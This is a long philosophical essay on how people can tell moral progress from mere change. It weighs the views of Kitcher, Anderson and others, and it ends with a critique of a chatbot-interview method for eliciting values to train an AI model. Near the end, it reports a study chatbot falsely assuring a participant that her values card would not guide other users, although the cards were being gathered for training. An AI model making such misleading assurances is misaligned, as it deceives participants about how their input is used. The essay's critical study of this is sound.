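In *A method for moral progress* (2022), Kitcher distinguishes two kinds of moral problem. In problems of exclusion, oppressed people complain and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, oppressed people accept their society's judgement of them and don't protest. Their society treats certain ways of living as suitable for one group but not another, though some members of the second group could live well in those ways. At least some of those members agree that such a life isn't for them, and in the extreme case everyone agrees. Kitcher's main example is the limits societies have set on women.

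Complete false consciousness is the hardest case for any test from the inside. Kitcher's method starts with a complaint, so people can't use it if nobody complains. Nobody complains in a society with no moral problem either, so people can't tell from the lack of complaints which kind of society they live in.

Kitcher's remedy is for a society to check from time to time, even when nobody objects, whether it can justify reserving certain ways of living for certain groups. People decide which checks are urgent by estimating how much suffering and confinement there would be if the accepted view were unwarranted. Kitcher adds that if someone in a debate already under way says women needn't get a sympathetic hearing about politics because politics isn't for women, people should examine that view separately.

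Lane doubts that Kitcher's account allows this remedy. If moral problems begin with complaints, a society without complaints has nothing to review. Kitcher might answer that women accepted their limits only because men had long controlled what counted as moral knowledge. Lane replies that a belief with a bad origin could still survive in better conditions, and some women might keep theirs even if they were completely free. Kitcher could also say that these women are missing a better life, but that would appeal to a standard outside the procedure. Lane would rather give up the idea that a society without complaints does wrong by failing to progress. He thinks people almost always learn that something is morally wrong because somebody tells them.

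That is a serious drawback, because it excuses a society just where oppression has succeeded most completely. Periodic review is also less hopeless than Lane makes it sound. He finds it silly to start moral deliberation every so often just to be on the safe side, since people can't search for problems they can't imagine. But Kitcher tells them to search among the rules that close some ways of living to some groups, and anyone can list those rules. The bigger problem for Kitcher is that his instruction to look there rests on a moral view, that unequal limits need a justification.

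The charge of false consciousness can just as easily support the opposite change. Suppose a society that had opened careers to women went back to keeping them at home. Its members could say that women used to live under false consciousness, because schools and employers had taught them to want careers and to stop noticing what they were losing. On its own, the charge can be used to defend whatever change people have just made.

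Some of the errors behind false consciousness are factual, though, and these offer a better test. Lane lists several, including the beliefs that a practice is natural or inevitable and that what suits the dominant group suits everyone. Beliefs that make themselves seem true are especially easy to check. People who think girls can't learn mathematics won't teach it to them, and will then notice how few women know any. Teaching some girls mathematics would expose the mistake even to those who made it. People who changed their minds about women's education after finding this out have a reason beyond their new value, which people who moved in the opposite direction would probably lack.

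### Conversation and power

The suffragists did not win the vote through sympathetic conversation. Kellogg recalls that officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor to vote in 1872, and that when she took her case to the US Supreme Court, nine male justices ruled against her. In her comment on Kitcher's lectures, Srinivasan says that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the dominated eventually seized some power. Jaeggi, another commentator, holds that progress comes at least partly through social struggles that respond to crises and deep contradictions in a society.

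Kitcher concedes that struggles for power, including violent ones, were central in bringing about his model cases. He says he wants to find conditions and reforms that would make such struggles less necessary, and adds that history alone can't show how far people could get peacefully. Testini finds this too simple, since boycotts, sit-ins and street protests are neither violent nor much like an ideal conversation. Kitcher treats protest mainly as a signal that there may be a problem, and the reasoning comes afterwards.

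In Testini's view, this assumes that ignorance and prejudice are the main obstacles to progress. Before the campaign against the slave trade began, many people in Britain already seem to have known that slavery was wrong. Its defenders in Parliament relied mostly on economic necessity and admitted it was morally troubling. Protesters in a case like this need to make people act on a conclusion they have already reached, rather than start a conversation.

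Kellogg thinks that neither conversation nor the seizure of power explains how people change firm preferences. He cites the American dispute over assisted dying. Jack Kevorkian, a doctor, invented a machine that only the patient could activate, and a court convicted him of homicide in 1999. Kellogg credits the case with moving the debate beyond whether assisted dying is suicide or homicide, and many places now permit it under set conditions.

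These objections are about what causes moral change, and Kitcher's criterion can hold even if they are correct. A change that came through war can still be progress if people in an ideal conversation would have endorsed it. But this makes the criterion harder to use from the inside, because we can find out how a change happened but can only guess what those people would have concluded.

Jaeggi judges a change by its process and prefers to look at what actually happened. In *The Dialectics of Progress* (2016), she allows that people may recognise progress only by diagnosing regression. In *Progress and Regression*, she writes of second-order problems, which are failures in the systems meant to solve a society's problems. A town might settle every complaint it hears about hiring while its only newspaper keeps other complaints hidden. Townspeople who used Kitcher's method on the complaints they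 heard would miss this failure.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, finds Jaeggi's commitment to process unjustified and sees nothing objectionable in simply identifying cases of moral progress. He is surely right about abolition, since people are far more confident that it was progress than they are of any theory of progress. But people who are unsure about a recent change of their own still need some way to tell whether it belongs with the clear cases.

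### From an ideal conversation to a citizens' panel

Kitcher has since tried to make the conversation more feasible. In *The Rich and the Poor* (2025), he argues that governments have failed on global poverty, inequality and climate change partly because they stopped asking ethical questions. According to Brian Berkey's review, Kitcher blames what he calls mutualism, the idea that a policy should leave every party better off than it is now. Since rich countries start with more bargaining power, the resulting policies do little for the poor.

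Kitcher proposes gathering representative samples of the people concerned, as in a town meeting, and having them look for conclusions everyone can tolerate. The results would at least inform elected officials. Such panels already exist at smaller scales, and Kitcher thinks the evidence from them eases the worry that educated or eloquent people will dominate. In the conversation Julia Hermann describes in Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he called France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start and hoped that similar groups around the world would then talk to each other.

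A real panel has an advantage over an ideal one for judging whether a change was progress, because its verdict can surprise people. The first town could assemble a panel of employers, rejected applicants and neglected grandparents, which might recommend undoing part of the change. If the panel endorsed the change instead, that would be some evidence of progress, and agreement from a second panel with different members would add to it.

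The book also asks governments to judge policies by the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be, instead of by total income. Anyone judging a change can then check whether more people are able to read or live in good health. But this measure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the conversation alone makes a change progress. If a panel endorsed a policy that left people able to do less, Kitcher would have to decide whether to trust the panel or the measure.

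Berkey doubts that panels would work as well on a global scale, where people share fewer ethical commitments and their interests clash more sharply. Animals and future generations can't take part at all, so the participants would have to work out for themselves what these groups are owed. Berkey observes that this is the kind of individual reflection Kitcher finds inadequate.

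## Can the way a change came about show that people learned something?

Kitcher's criterion depends on what people would conclude in a hypothetical conversation. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, prefers to look at what people did. Her main case is the abolition of slavery, which she regards as great progress. But Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, asks whether anything about how people's beliefs changed would point to progress even if we didn't assume today's beliefs are right.

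Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that when norms change through learning or discovery, we have a reason to believe that the new norms are better. She says people can discover better norms by reducing the biases in their moral thinking, or by carrying out experiments in living, in which they try out a moral principle and judge it by what life under it is like.

Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, explain the idea by comparing it with medicine. Suppose patients who take a new drug tend to recover. The doctors may have picked patients who were already improving, or nobody may have recorded the side effects. People have much better reason to trust the drug if they know how researchers tested it. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't bias the results, and a long follow-up will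 catch harms that appear late. Similarly, new values deserve more trust if people adopted them in conditions that made it hard to fool themselves.

The word "learning" implies success, since nobody can learn something false, such as that the earth is flat. People who say they learned that slavery is wrong are already asserting that it is wrong, so their claim is circular as evidence that their values improved. To avoid this, they have to describe the process in terms that someone who rejects the result could also accept, such as who took part and whose predictions came true.

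### The biases of the powerful

Philosophers often test a moral principle by imagining a case and noting how they react to it. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, an episode of the podcast Examining Ethics, Anderson calls this simulated deliberation. People often regret real decisions they considered carefully, and she expects decisions about imaginary cases to be worse, since nobody has to live with them. Those imagining the cases also tend to be privileged. If they can impose their rules on people who have little choice but to comply, she thinks the rules will favour the powerful.

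She therefore wants moral inquiry to have techniques, similar to the blind trial, for counteracting the biases of privilege and power. She claims only that conclusions reached with these techniques deserve more confidence than conclusions reached without them, not that they must be true. One technique, which she calls contention, is open and disruptive challenge by the people a norm burdens.

Her example of a biased thinker is Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, but he proposed freeing slaves gradually, under a scheme that would have kept many in bondage for decades. He feared that sudden emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the owners. Anderson concludes that he cared less about the subjection of Black slaves than about that of white women.

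She may well be right, but the inconsistency doesn't prove it. Condorcet could have replied that giving women the vote would bankrupt nobody. His two policies reveal a bias only if his fear about the economy was badly founded, or if he gave the owners' losses too much weight against decades of enslaved people's lives. Whether the fear was well founded is a question of fact, which emancipation later tested. But how much weight the losses deserved is a moral question, and it is harder to see how examining Condorcet's reasoning for bias could settle it.

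The change in attitudes towards gay people is a closer parallel to the blind trial. Anderson credits much of it to the many gay people who came out to relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already trusted them. These people had formed their opinion of the person before learning the fact that would have prejudiced it. A father who believed that gay men were unreliable now had to reconcile that belief with having relied on his son for thirty years. He could do this without first accepting any new moral principle.

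### Mill, Dewey and the idea of a moral experiment

John Stuart Mill, whose phrase Anderson and Kitcher both use, wanted people to be free to try out different ways of life. He had been through such an experiment himself. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty Mill fell into a long depression, and reading poetry helped him out of it. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) argues that people test an idea of the good through their experience of living by it. On her account, such tests reveal what theories like Bentham's leave out, including the difference between higher and lower pleasures.

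The American philosopher John Dewey applied the idea to whole societies. Fuerstein explains in *Democratic Experiments* that Dewey regarded a value judgement as a hypothesis. Someone who says that a value is worth living by predicts that doing so will remove some dissatisfaction with the way people live now, and that people will still think the value worth living by when they know all the consequences. The prediction can fail because the dissatisfaction persists, because people find the means unacceptable, or because the new value damages something else they care about.

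Unlike approval, an experiment in living can turn out badly by the standards of the people who wanted it.

### Why so few slaveholders changed their minds

John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", once captained slave ships. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. As a captain, Newton already knew what happened on slave ships and held the Christian principles that he later thought condemned the trade.

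Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that in the United States the standard tools of moral philosophy largely failed to correct the biases of slavery's defenders. The Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, didn't settle the dispute because both sides accepted it and disagreed about how it applied. A slaveholder could point out that a judge doesn't release every prisoner just because he would want to go free in the prisoner's place. He could then say that the rule requires only what one might reasonably wish for in another's station, which for a slave meant enough food and a mild master. He could give the same answer when asked to imagine himself as a slave. Appealing to the equality of all souls before God didn't help either, since he could agree and say that this equality concerned the next world.

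Philosophers also use reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Anderson thinks this method didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' premises about race, authority and the Bible.

Argument did sometimes change people's minds about slavery. William Henry Brisbane, who came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, attacked slavery's religious critics as editor of a Baptist newspaper in 1835. According to Furman University's *William Henry Brisbane*, he changed sides after failing to refute an antislavery argument by the educator Francis Wayland. One case doesn't refute a claim about slaveholders in general, but by Anderson's standards Brisbane is a good example of learning, because his interests favored slavery and he had set out to prove Wayland wrong.

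Arguments may also have worked better on people with less at stake. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and few of them can have owned slaves. This supports Anderson's view that power was the obstacle, but it also makes the Golden Rule's failure to persuade slaveholders weak evidence of how it affected other people.

Facts were harder to reinterpret. Slavery's defenders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better cared for than wage workers in the North. Anderson told Examining Ethics that a continuous stream of slaves escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south asking for masters. This is the best evidence in her account because it bears directly on a claim slaveholders made and would have looked quite different if they had been right.

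Some defenders of slavery still explained away the escapes. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. His theory accounts for the escapes, but it doesn't explain why Northern workers stayed where they were.

### What emancipation tested

Fuerstein, summarising Anderson's work, recounts that before Britain freed its slaves, people assumed former slaves wouldn't work beyond bare subsistence unless forced to. This belief, which emancipation tested, rested largely on the view that Black people were naturally lazy and indifferent to any pleasure beyond survival.

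In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. Each began with an attempt to keep the plantations going. In Haiti, slaves began an uprising in 1791 and won their freedom. Toussaint Louverture, who came to govern the colony, then kept field workers on the plantations under military discipline in return for a share of the crop. In Jamaica, the British government made most former slaves work unpaid for their old owners as "apprentices" from 1834 to 1838. In the American South after the Civil War, planters still wanted gangs working under an overseer, and several states passed laws to punish Black people who had no labour contract.

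Freed people wanted land of their own, control over their working day and the right to keep their wives and children out of the fields, whereas many white opponents of slavery had pictured them doing the same plantation work for wages. In Haiti, small farms gradually replaced most of the plantations. In Jamaica, thousands left the estates to grow food for themselves and local markets. In the American South, families refused gang work and mostly ended up as sharecroppers, farming a plot for part of the crop. This gave them some control over their time but left many in debt.

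Anderson concludes that these disputes over the terms of labour helped shape people's understanding of freedom and partly corrected racist views of Black people. She finds that in all three places, freed people won more freedom than they would have gained from the moral arguments of many white abolitionists.

This is a better sign of learning than abolition alone would be, because the experiment also corrected people on the winning side. White abolitionists who had been right about slavery found that their idea of freedom was too narrow. If trying out a value only ever confirms what its supporters already believed, it is hard to know whether they were really testing it.

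Many white Americans did not learn from the evidence, though, and went on calling Black workers lazy for another century.

### Who reads the result?

Planters judged emancipation by sugar output. In Jamaica, output fell by about half, and critics took this as proof that emancipation had failed. Output held up in Barbados, where planters owned nearly all the land and freed people had few places to go.

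The planters were right that sugar production would fall after emancipation, but wrong that the reason would be freed people's aversion to work. The people who left the estates worked to clear and farm their own plots. So the two sides could disagree about whether emancipation had succeeded and still, if they were honest, agree that this belief, which had been used to justify slavery, was false.

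Fuerstein reports Anderson's view that wages turned out to be enough to keep people productive, and that industry made prosperity depend much less on plantation labour. The second point is weaker evidence than the first, because factories would have made plantations less important whether or not freed people worked hard.

According to Blunden and Lane, she also requires anyone judging an experiment to count the harms and benefits to everybody it affected. That rules out judging emancipation by sugar production alone. But counting everyone doesn't settle how to weigh a planter's bankruptcy against a field hand's freedom to go home at noon, and people who disagreed about slavery would have disagreed about that too. Experiments in living can therefore refute the predictions people use to defend a moral view more easily than the view itself.

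### Does calling something a bias assume the verdict?

In everyday speech, calling a judgement biased is a criticism. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, points out that "bias" can also mean any leaning or tendency, and that people couldn't come to know the world without biases in this neutral sense. Abolitionists had such leanings too. Correcting bias can't mean removing all of them, so Anderson needs a way to pick out the harmful ones.

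A person could identify unreliable moral beliefs by how they arose. Medical researchers know that hope distorts judgement, so they insist on blind trials without first knowing whether a particular drug works. Similarly, one might distrust any moral belief whose holders benefit from it, can force others to live by it, and cannot be safely contradicted. Slaveholders' beliefs fit this description whether or not slavery is wrong.

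The difficulty is deciding whose objections matter. Hardly anyone accuses a farmer of biased inquiry for not consulting his cattle. A slaveholder who thinks that slaves have no moral standing will see no more reason to consult them than the farmer sees to consult his cattle. Anyone who calls the exclusion of slaves a bias must already think that they have moral standing.

Blunden and Lane make this objection to Anderson, much as Srinivasan did to Kitcher. Anderson writes that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity", which they think presupposes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing, whatever their relationship to us. Universalism is fairly recent, and a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries found wide variation in support for it. If Anderson's method depends on universalism, it can't show that the rise of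 universalism was itself progress. Her own theory of morality also seems to presuppose universalism, because it holds that right and wrong consist in the principles that everybody could will together.

Anderson has a good reply to actual slaveholders. She notes that people who reason in a politically motivated way, such as opponents of gun control who play down evidence that threatens their group's identity and standing, rely on deeper values that all sides treat as beyond question. She is discussing modern disputes over facts, but the point fits the defenders of slavery well. They wouldn't have written volumes about how contented slaves were if they had thought that slaves' contentment didn't matter. Having made the claim, they had no good reason to ignore what slaves said and did about it. The reply fails only against someone who openly says that slaves' happiness doesn't matter, and no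 method that works from the inside is likely to persuade him.

Blunden and Lane try to repair the method with what they call a pragmatic genealogy, a history meant to show what an idea is useful for. In medieval Europe the Church banned marriage between cousins and other relatives, which weakened clans and forced people to deal with strangers. Norms that grant strangers equal standing help people cooperate in such a society, but only if people sincerely believe in them, since nobody trusts a partner who is decent only when it is in their own interest. Blunden and Lane think this should give people in large, anonymous societies some confidence in relying on universalism, though they don't think it makes universalism true or even morally justified.

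The repair only partly succeeds. The Atlantic slave trade also depended on cooperation among strangers. Shipowners, insurers and lenders trusted one another across an ocean, yet for centuries they denied any standing to the enslaved people on board. A later step in the same history helps more. By the Enlightenment, Blunden and Lane argue, equality had become the starting point of debate, and anyone who wanted to treat people unequally had to give reasons, such as a theory of racial difference. Anderson's methods can check reasons of this kind.

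The charge of circularity applies much more to some changes than to others. Blunden and Lane point out that universalism leaves open where proper care for one's own family ends and nepotism begins. So people in the town that gave up hiring relatives can use Anderson's methods to examine that change without assuming the answer.

### When the same process misfires

If we trust Anderson's methods because they led to abolition, we can't then use them to show that abolition was progress. She can avoid this circle if her reasons for trusting them come from somewhere else, such as what medicine has learned about wishful thinking. Abolition then illustrates the methods but is only weak evidence of how often they work. To find that out, we would need many other cases, including changes that came about in the same way and turned out badly.

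The American campaign against alcohol looks like a counterexample. Women who had no vote, and who often suffered most from men's drinking, organised in huge numbers against brewers and saloon owners with money and political friends. Prohibition began in 1920, and most Americans soon came to regard it as a mistake. People without power had challenged people who had it, and the result was still bad policy. But Americans found this out by living under Prohibition, and they repealed it in 1933. Of Anderson's two methods, learning from experience corrected a mistake that had come from the powerless challenging the powerful.

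Anderson accepts that social movements are not inherently progressive. When her interviewer remarked that the National Rifle Association had adopted the abolitionists' techniques, she agreed that we have to ask what distinguishes the movements likely to lead to moral learning. She suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. This is a reasonable test, but almost every movement believes it passes, and to check the "truth" part we would already need to know which side was right.

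History's clearest cases of moral progress may also have come about by methods that have nothing in common, a possibility that *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* leaves open. If so, bias correction might be reliable for some kinds of moral change and useless for others, and nobody could tell from the case of abolition which kind a new change was.

Fuerstein raises the more worrying possibility that experiments change the people who take part in them. If the civil rights movement had never happened and a movement for even worse racial segregation had succeeded instead, people who grew up under the new system would probably have come to think it just. Their endorsement would not show that it was just.

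Fuerstein replies that the two experiments fare differently in democracies. Some of the people hurt by a bad change will be able to recognise the harm, speak up and organise, so the change will tend not to last. Good changes tend to last because they improve what people know. After American schools began to desegregate, more white people got to know Black people in ordinary circumstances, which made the old objections harder to believe. He doubts that any general argument connects moral progress with better knowledge in this way, and he admits that abolition itself didn't happen under democratic conditions.

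His reply would be little comfort to the victims of the worse segregation, who might wait generations for it to collapse. But the contrast he draws is useful, and people can check it now. Segregation keeps people apart, which removes evidence that might count against it. Integration brings them together, so its supporters could have been shown to be wrong. If Black and white pupils had been unable to learn in the same room, everyone would have seen it.

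### What people who claim to have learned would have to show

Suppose people in the first town say they learned to hire on merit. Following Anderson's approach, we would look at the town's records before its residents' opinions. If employers predicted beforehand that hiring strangers would go wrong, for instance that strangers would steal or leave within months, we can count the thefts and departures. If nobody made a prediction, people in the town may have changed their minds, but they didn't run much of an experiment.

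We would also want to know whether workers who could choose were leaving for a neighbouring town where employers still favour their relatives, or arriving from it. It would help to hear from the old people who used to count on finding jobs for their grandchildren, and to know whether they could complain without penalty. An employer who stopped hiring his nephews and lost money as a result would be a more convincing witness than the applicants who got the jobs.

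Finally, the townspeople should be able to name something about open hiring that surprised them, such as a need to support old people that no reformer had foreseen.

Or perhaps none of this happened, and employers stopped hiring their cousins because a railway arrived, skilled workers became easy to find, and hiring family was no longer profitable. The town might be better for it, but its people would be wrong to say that the change came from learning.

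## Must those affected be heard before a change counts as progress?

Suppose no railway reached the first town, and its employers gave up hiring relatives after a winter of honest discussion among themselves. They didn't ask the outsiders who had gone without work, or the old people who were counting on jobs for their grandchildren. Anderson would trust their conclusion less than if both groups had been able to object. In her lecture on free labour, she holds that people are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret an experiment in living. But the employers might have been right anyway, so hearing those affected is an indicator of progress, not what makes a change progress.

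### Why thinking it over alone is not enough

An employer could go for years without learning how a rejected applicant got through the winter, and he might prefer not to know. In *Disruption*, the political theorist Clarissa Hayward calls this motivated ignorance. She explains in The Common Reader's *This Is What Democracy Looks Like* that it is closely related to motivated reasoning, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they want to believe. Hayward thinks the most basic job of protest is to interrupt this ignorance, though many people think of protest as a bid for public sympathy. In her view, protest begins when people jointly stop cooperating with the arrangement that allowed the ignorance.

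Thinking harder doesn't reliably help, because people also use moral reasoning to defend what suits them. Jaggar and Tobin argue in *Situating Moral Justification* that several influential accounts of how to justify moral claims are easily used to rationalise the claims of people with more social power.

Anderson told Examining Ethics that her question is how we can know what we owe to each other. A debtor who works out alone what he owes can settle on a figure that suits him. If his creditor is in the room, she can dispute it, and he has to reply. Anderson wants the powerless to be able to make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms", a phrase the philosopher Agnes Tam quotes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*.

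People who live under a norm may also know things about it that its critics don't. White abolitionists tended to think slavery was wrong because it was cruel and left people in need, and so they owed slaves sympathy and protection. As Tam recounts Anderson's argument, Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding freedom, dignity and full political and legal rights.

In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams calls what such movements do "engaged moral inquiry". She argues that injustice is more than the absence of justice, and that people can understand it only by closely examining what it is like to suffer it. Part of this inquiry is finding words for wrongs that had no name. Before American feminists began to speak of sexual harassment in the 1970s, a woman who left a job because of it would have struggled to say what had happened to her.

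### Consulted, in charge or able to disrupt

The requirement that those affected be heard could mean that others must consult them, that they must have the final say, or that they must be able to disrupt things until someone responds.

Consulting people is of little use when they depend on whoever is asking. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, told of a slave who met his master on the road, did not recognize him, and admitted that his master treated him badly. Within weeks the man learned that he was to be sold to a trader from Georgia for saying so.

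Giving the affected the last word has a different problem. In the town, family hiring harms outsiders and open hiring harms old people. If the people harmed by a norm decide whether to keep it, each group can veto the other's preferred norm. A woman under false consciousness could also veto the change that would free her. The last word makes more sense as a right than as a source of knowledge. A patient's refusal settles whether the surgeon may operate, but not whether the operation would have helped.

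In her 2015 address, Anderson argues that the oppressed need the power to disrupt, because the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires". She also wants the oppressed to do the challenging themselves, since their actions can refute what others say about them. Black soldiers, for example, undermined the claim that Black people were unfit for freedom. Levine (2019), in *The Role of Social Movements in Fostering Sounder Public Judgment*, quotes Martin Luther King's remark that protesters don't create tension but "bring to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive".

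Some political philosophers hold that citizens who want to change the law must give one another reasons that everyone could reasonably accept, a norm known as public reason. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Are the Oppressed Morally Entitled to Resort to Disruption and Violence?* concedes to critics that public reason forbids disruptive protest. Smith reports in the Journal of Deliberative Democracy that theorists of democratic discussion increasingly accept such protest as a response to inequality and exclusion. But that dispute is about whether people may disrupt, and even a wrongful strike can reveal that the workers aren't content.

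Disruption may also be unnecessary where people can get an answer through a court, a union or a vote. A more workable condition is that people the change disadvantages can object without penalty and get a reply they can dispute. Anderson is probably right that slaves could have got this only through disruption, but a rejected applicant might get it at a town meeting.

### Movements that go the wrong way

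Anderson accepts that social movements can be reactionary, and Moody-Adams tries to distinguish regressive movements from progressive ones. She says regressive movements often begin as a backlash against progressive ones and often reflect xenophobic populism driven by panic and fear. This may well describe many of them, but it isn't much help to people who are unsure whether the original change was progress, because they can't yet tell a backlash from a correction.

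Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, makes a similar objection to Jaeggi's idea that progress is a kind of learning. Supporters of Donald Trump, or of the German party AfD, would say that mass immigration was a failed experiment and that they have learned from experience. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but to explain why, he would point to their moral and factual mistakes, not to how they reached their views.

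On immigration, the affected-party condition does better than a general appeal to learning. People whose neighbourhoods have changed are affected and have a claim to an answer. Immigrants are affected too, and many of them can't vote. The condition doesn't determine how many people a country should admit, but it does imply that we should have less confidence in a policy that one group of affected people had no chance to dispute.

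Belonging to a movement also doesn't show that someone's opinion comes from experience. Levine cites the sociologist Ziad Munson's finding that many anti-abortion protesters had no strong opinion on abortion until activist networks recruited them. Presumably some of their opponents came to their views in the same way.

Iran in 1979 is a harder case. Levine describes a revolution that included religious revolutionaries, secular Marxists, merchants and civil libertarians, so a great many of the people harmed by the Shah's rule helped end it. They hardly discussed what should replace him, and settled on Ayatollah Khomeini as the most viable alternative. He then took power and destroyed all internal opposition.

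The condition can handle the case of Iran if it applies after a change as well as before it. Those who bear the costs of the new arrangement must be able to object to it, which Khomeini's opponents could not do. People can check this without first deciding whether the new arrangement is better. The condition favours open societies, and Fuerstein suspects that the idea of progress is itself tied to liberal commitments. But the condition can also be defended without relying on liberalism, because a government that silences its critics loses the reports it needs to learn when it is wrong.

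### Winning by strength

Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that people worry too much about how the public reacts to climate protests, and that it matters more whether a tactic disrupts elite decision makers. Levine also cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's claim that no nonviolent movement with the active participation of 3.5% of a country's population had ever failed. If victory depends on numbers and on how much trouble a movement can cause, a movement with a bad argument can win, and winning is weak evidence that the change was an improvement.

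Slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. The authorities eventually gave them some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a way to lodge formal complaints. Anderson thinks the resistance made officials see how badly masters behaved. Officials may instead have granted these rights to stop the unrest, and the concessions alone don't show which explanation is right.

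But officials who were persuaded by a protest should behave differently from officials who only gave in to pressure. Officials who only gave in will be tempted to take the concession back when the trouble stops. If they were persuaded, they can say what convinced them, and people who never felt any pressure will start to find the same reasons convincing. So the best evidence comes from the argument that a protest starts, including whether the protesters' opponents had a chance to answer, and the size of the protest matters much less.

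When those affected by a change disagree, they can't have the final say as a group, but their disagreement makes their testimony more informative. Levine thinks that some of the most robust discussions in American history took place inside the abolitionist, labour, feminist and civil rights movements. In 1961, for instance, civil rights activists met at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee to argue over whether to concentrate on registering voters or on mass civil disobedience, a debate that an outsider who listened only to the movement's slogans would have missed.

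### Speaking for those who cannot protest

If those affected had to speak for themselves before a change could count as progress, no improvement in the treatment of animals could ever count, and future people can't speak for themselves either.

Tam's history of the British campaign against the slave trade suggests that this requirement is too strong even for human beings. Most of the campaign's founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves, helped refute the claim that Africans were naturally slavish, but Black abolitionists remained a minority in the movement. Cugoano wanted to end slavery itself, which was more than most of the campaign asked for. Tam concludes that the campaign was waged on behalf of slaves rather than by them. Yet nearly everyone, including Tam, counts the end of the trade as progress.

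She also doubts that the campaign taught Britons that the trade was wrong, since many already thought so. In her view, the obstacle was a social norm, which abolitionists overcame by appealing to national honour. Even John Newton, the slave-ship captain whom Anderson uses as an example of moral learning, may have changed his mind before the campaign began and spoken up only afterward, though historians disagree about this.

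Tam argues persuasively that slaves did not take part as equals, which counts against Anderson's strongest claims. But a weaker claim survives: representatives can do a good deal if the people they represent can inform and correct them. British abolitionists, for example, learned much of what they knew from interviews and other encounters with former slaves.

Animal Charity Evaluators compares British antislavery with today's animal advocacy, whose supporters also try to persuade people with little personal connection to the victims. The comparison fails in one important way, because Black abolitionists told white abolitionists when they had misunderstood, and animals can't correct their advocates like this. Researchers can observe which of two cages a hen prefers, which is some evidence, but they can't observe the preferences of future people. We can still call a change in how we treat animals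 or future people progress, but we should be less sure of the details.

### Sixty conversations about abortion

The moral graph trial offers a small test of whether a method can pick up what affected people know. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to search the interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. They found 60 conversations, which yielded 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%).

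They then tracked its rank as more participants voted. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as some evidence that their method brings out expertise without anyone having to pick the experts in advance. That would be an advantage because women who have faced the decision are a minority, and a simple vote can give too little weight to what they know.

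The result is suggestive, but it covers only one value. The other 47 or so conversations were spread over 19 values, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how those values fared. "Informed Autonomy" may have risen because women with experience recognised something important, or because Americans in general like the idea of informed choice. To tell which, we would need to know whether the most common values among people without the experience rose just as fast.

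The meaning of the gap between the two rankings depends on whether Alice's vote for Betty's value can also count towards Carla's, as PageRank assumes. If it can, PageRank's result reflects something that direct votes don't capture. If it can't, the rise is partly a product of the algorithm, and the people who judged the value directly became slightly less impressed with it over time.

People also disagree about who counts as affected. Klingefjord and colleagues treat women who have considered an abortion as the people with relevant experience, which is reasonable for a question about advice. But an opponent of abortion will say that the unborn child is harmed most and can't speak. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether she is right, so the affected-party condition can't settle it.

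### Can a private interview stand in for a protest?

In some ways private interviews work better than public meetings. Many women would not talk about an abortion at a public meeting. Interviews can also reveal dissent that a norm conceals. Tam cites evidence that many parents in imperial China knew it was cruel to bind their daughters' feet but did it because others expected it. An interviewer they trusted might have learned this long before anyone protested.

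The 15-minute session works quite well as consultation. But the participants don't have the last word, since other participants vote on each story and the researchers choose how to rank the results. They also can't disrupt anything, because someone who thinks the question is wrong can say so only to a chatbot designed to complete a card.

One published transcript shows what can go wrong. A Christian woman began by saying that abortion is murder. She later said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself, and that she had changed her mind as her faith matured. The method is supposed to capture experiences like hers. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow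 a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. When she objected again, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and finished.

The assurance was misleading at best, because the researchers were collecting cards to build a common target for training a model. Many people will be glad that her demand about other religions went no further, but nobody answered it. The interview turned her claim about what ChatGPT should tell other people into a description of what mattered to her, and she had no way to insist on the claim.

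Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and they designed the interview to look for the personal value behind such statements. By that definition, a slave's demand for abolition is ideological, and the interview might turn it into a values card about dignity or family that a kindly slaveholder could endorse. They expect conflicts that one side must lose to appear as loops in the moral graph. But no loop will appear if the interviews have already turned both sides' demands into compatible personal values.

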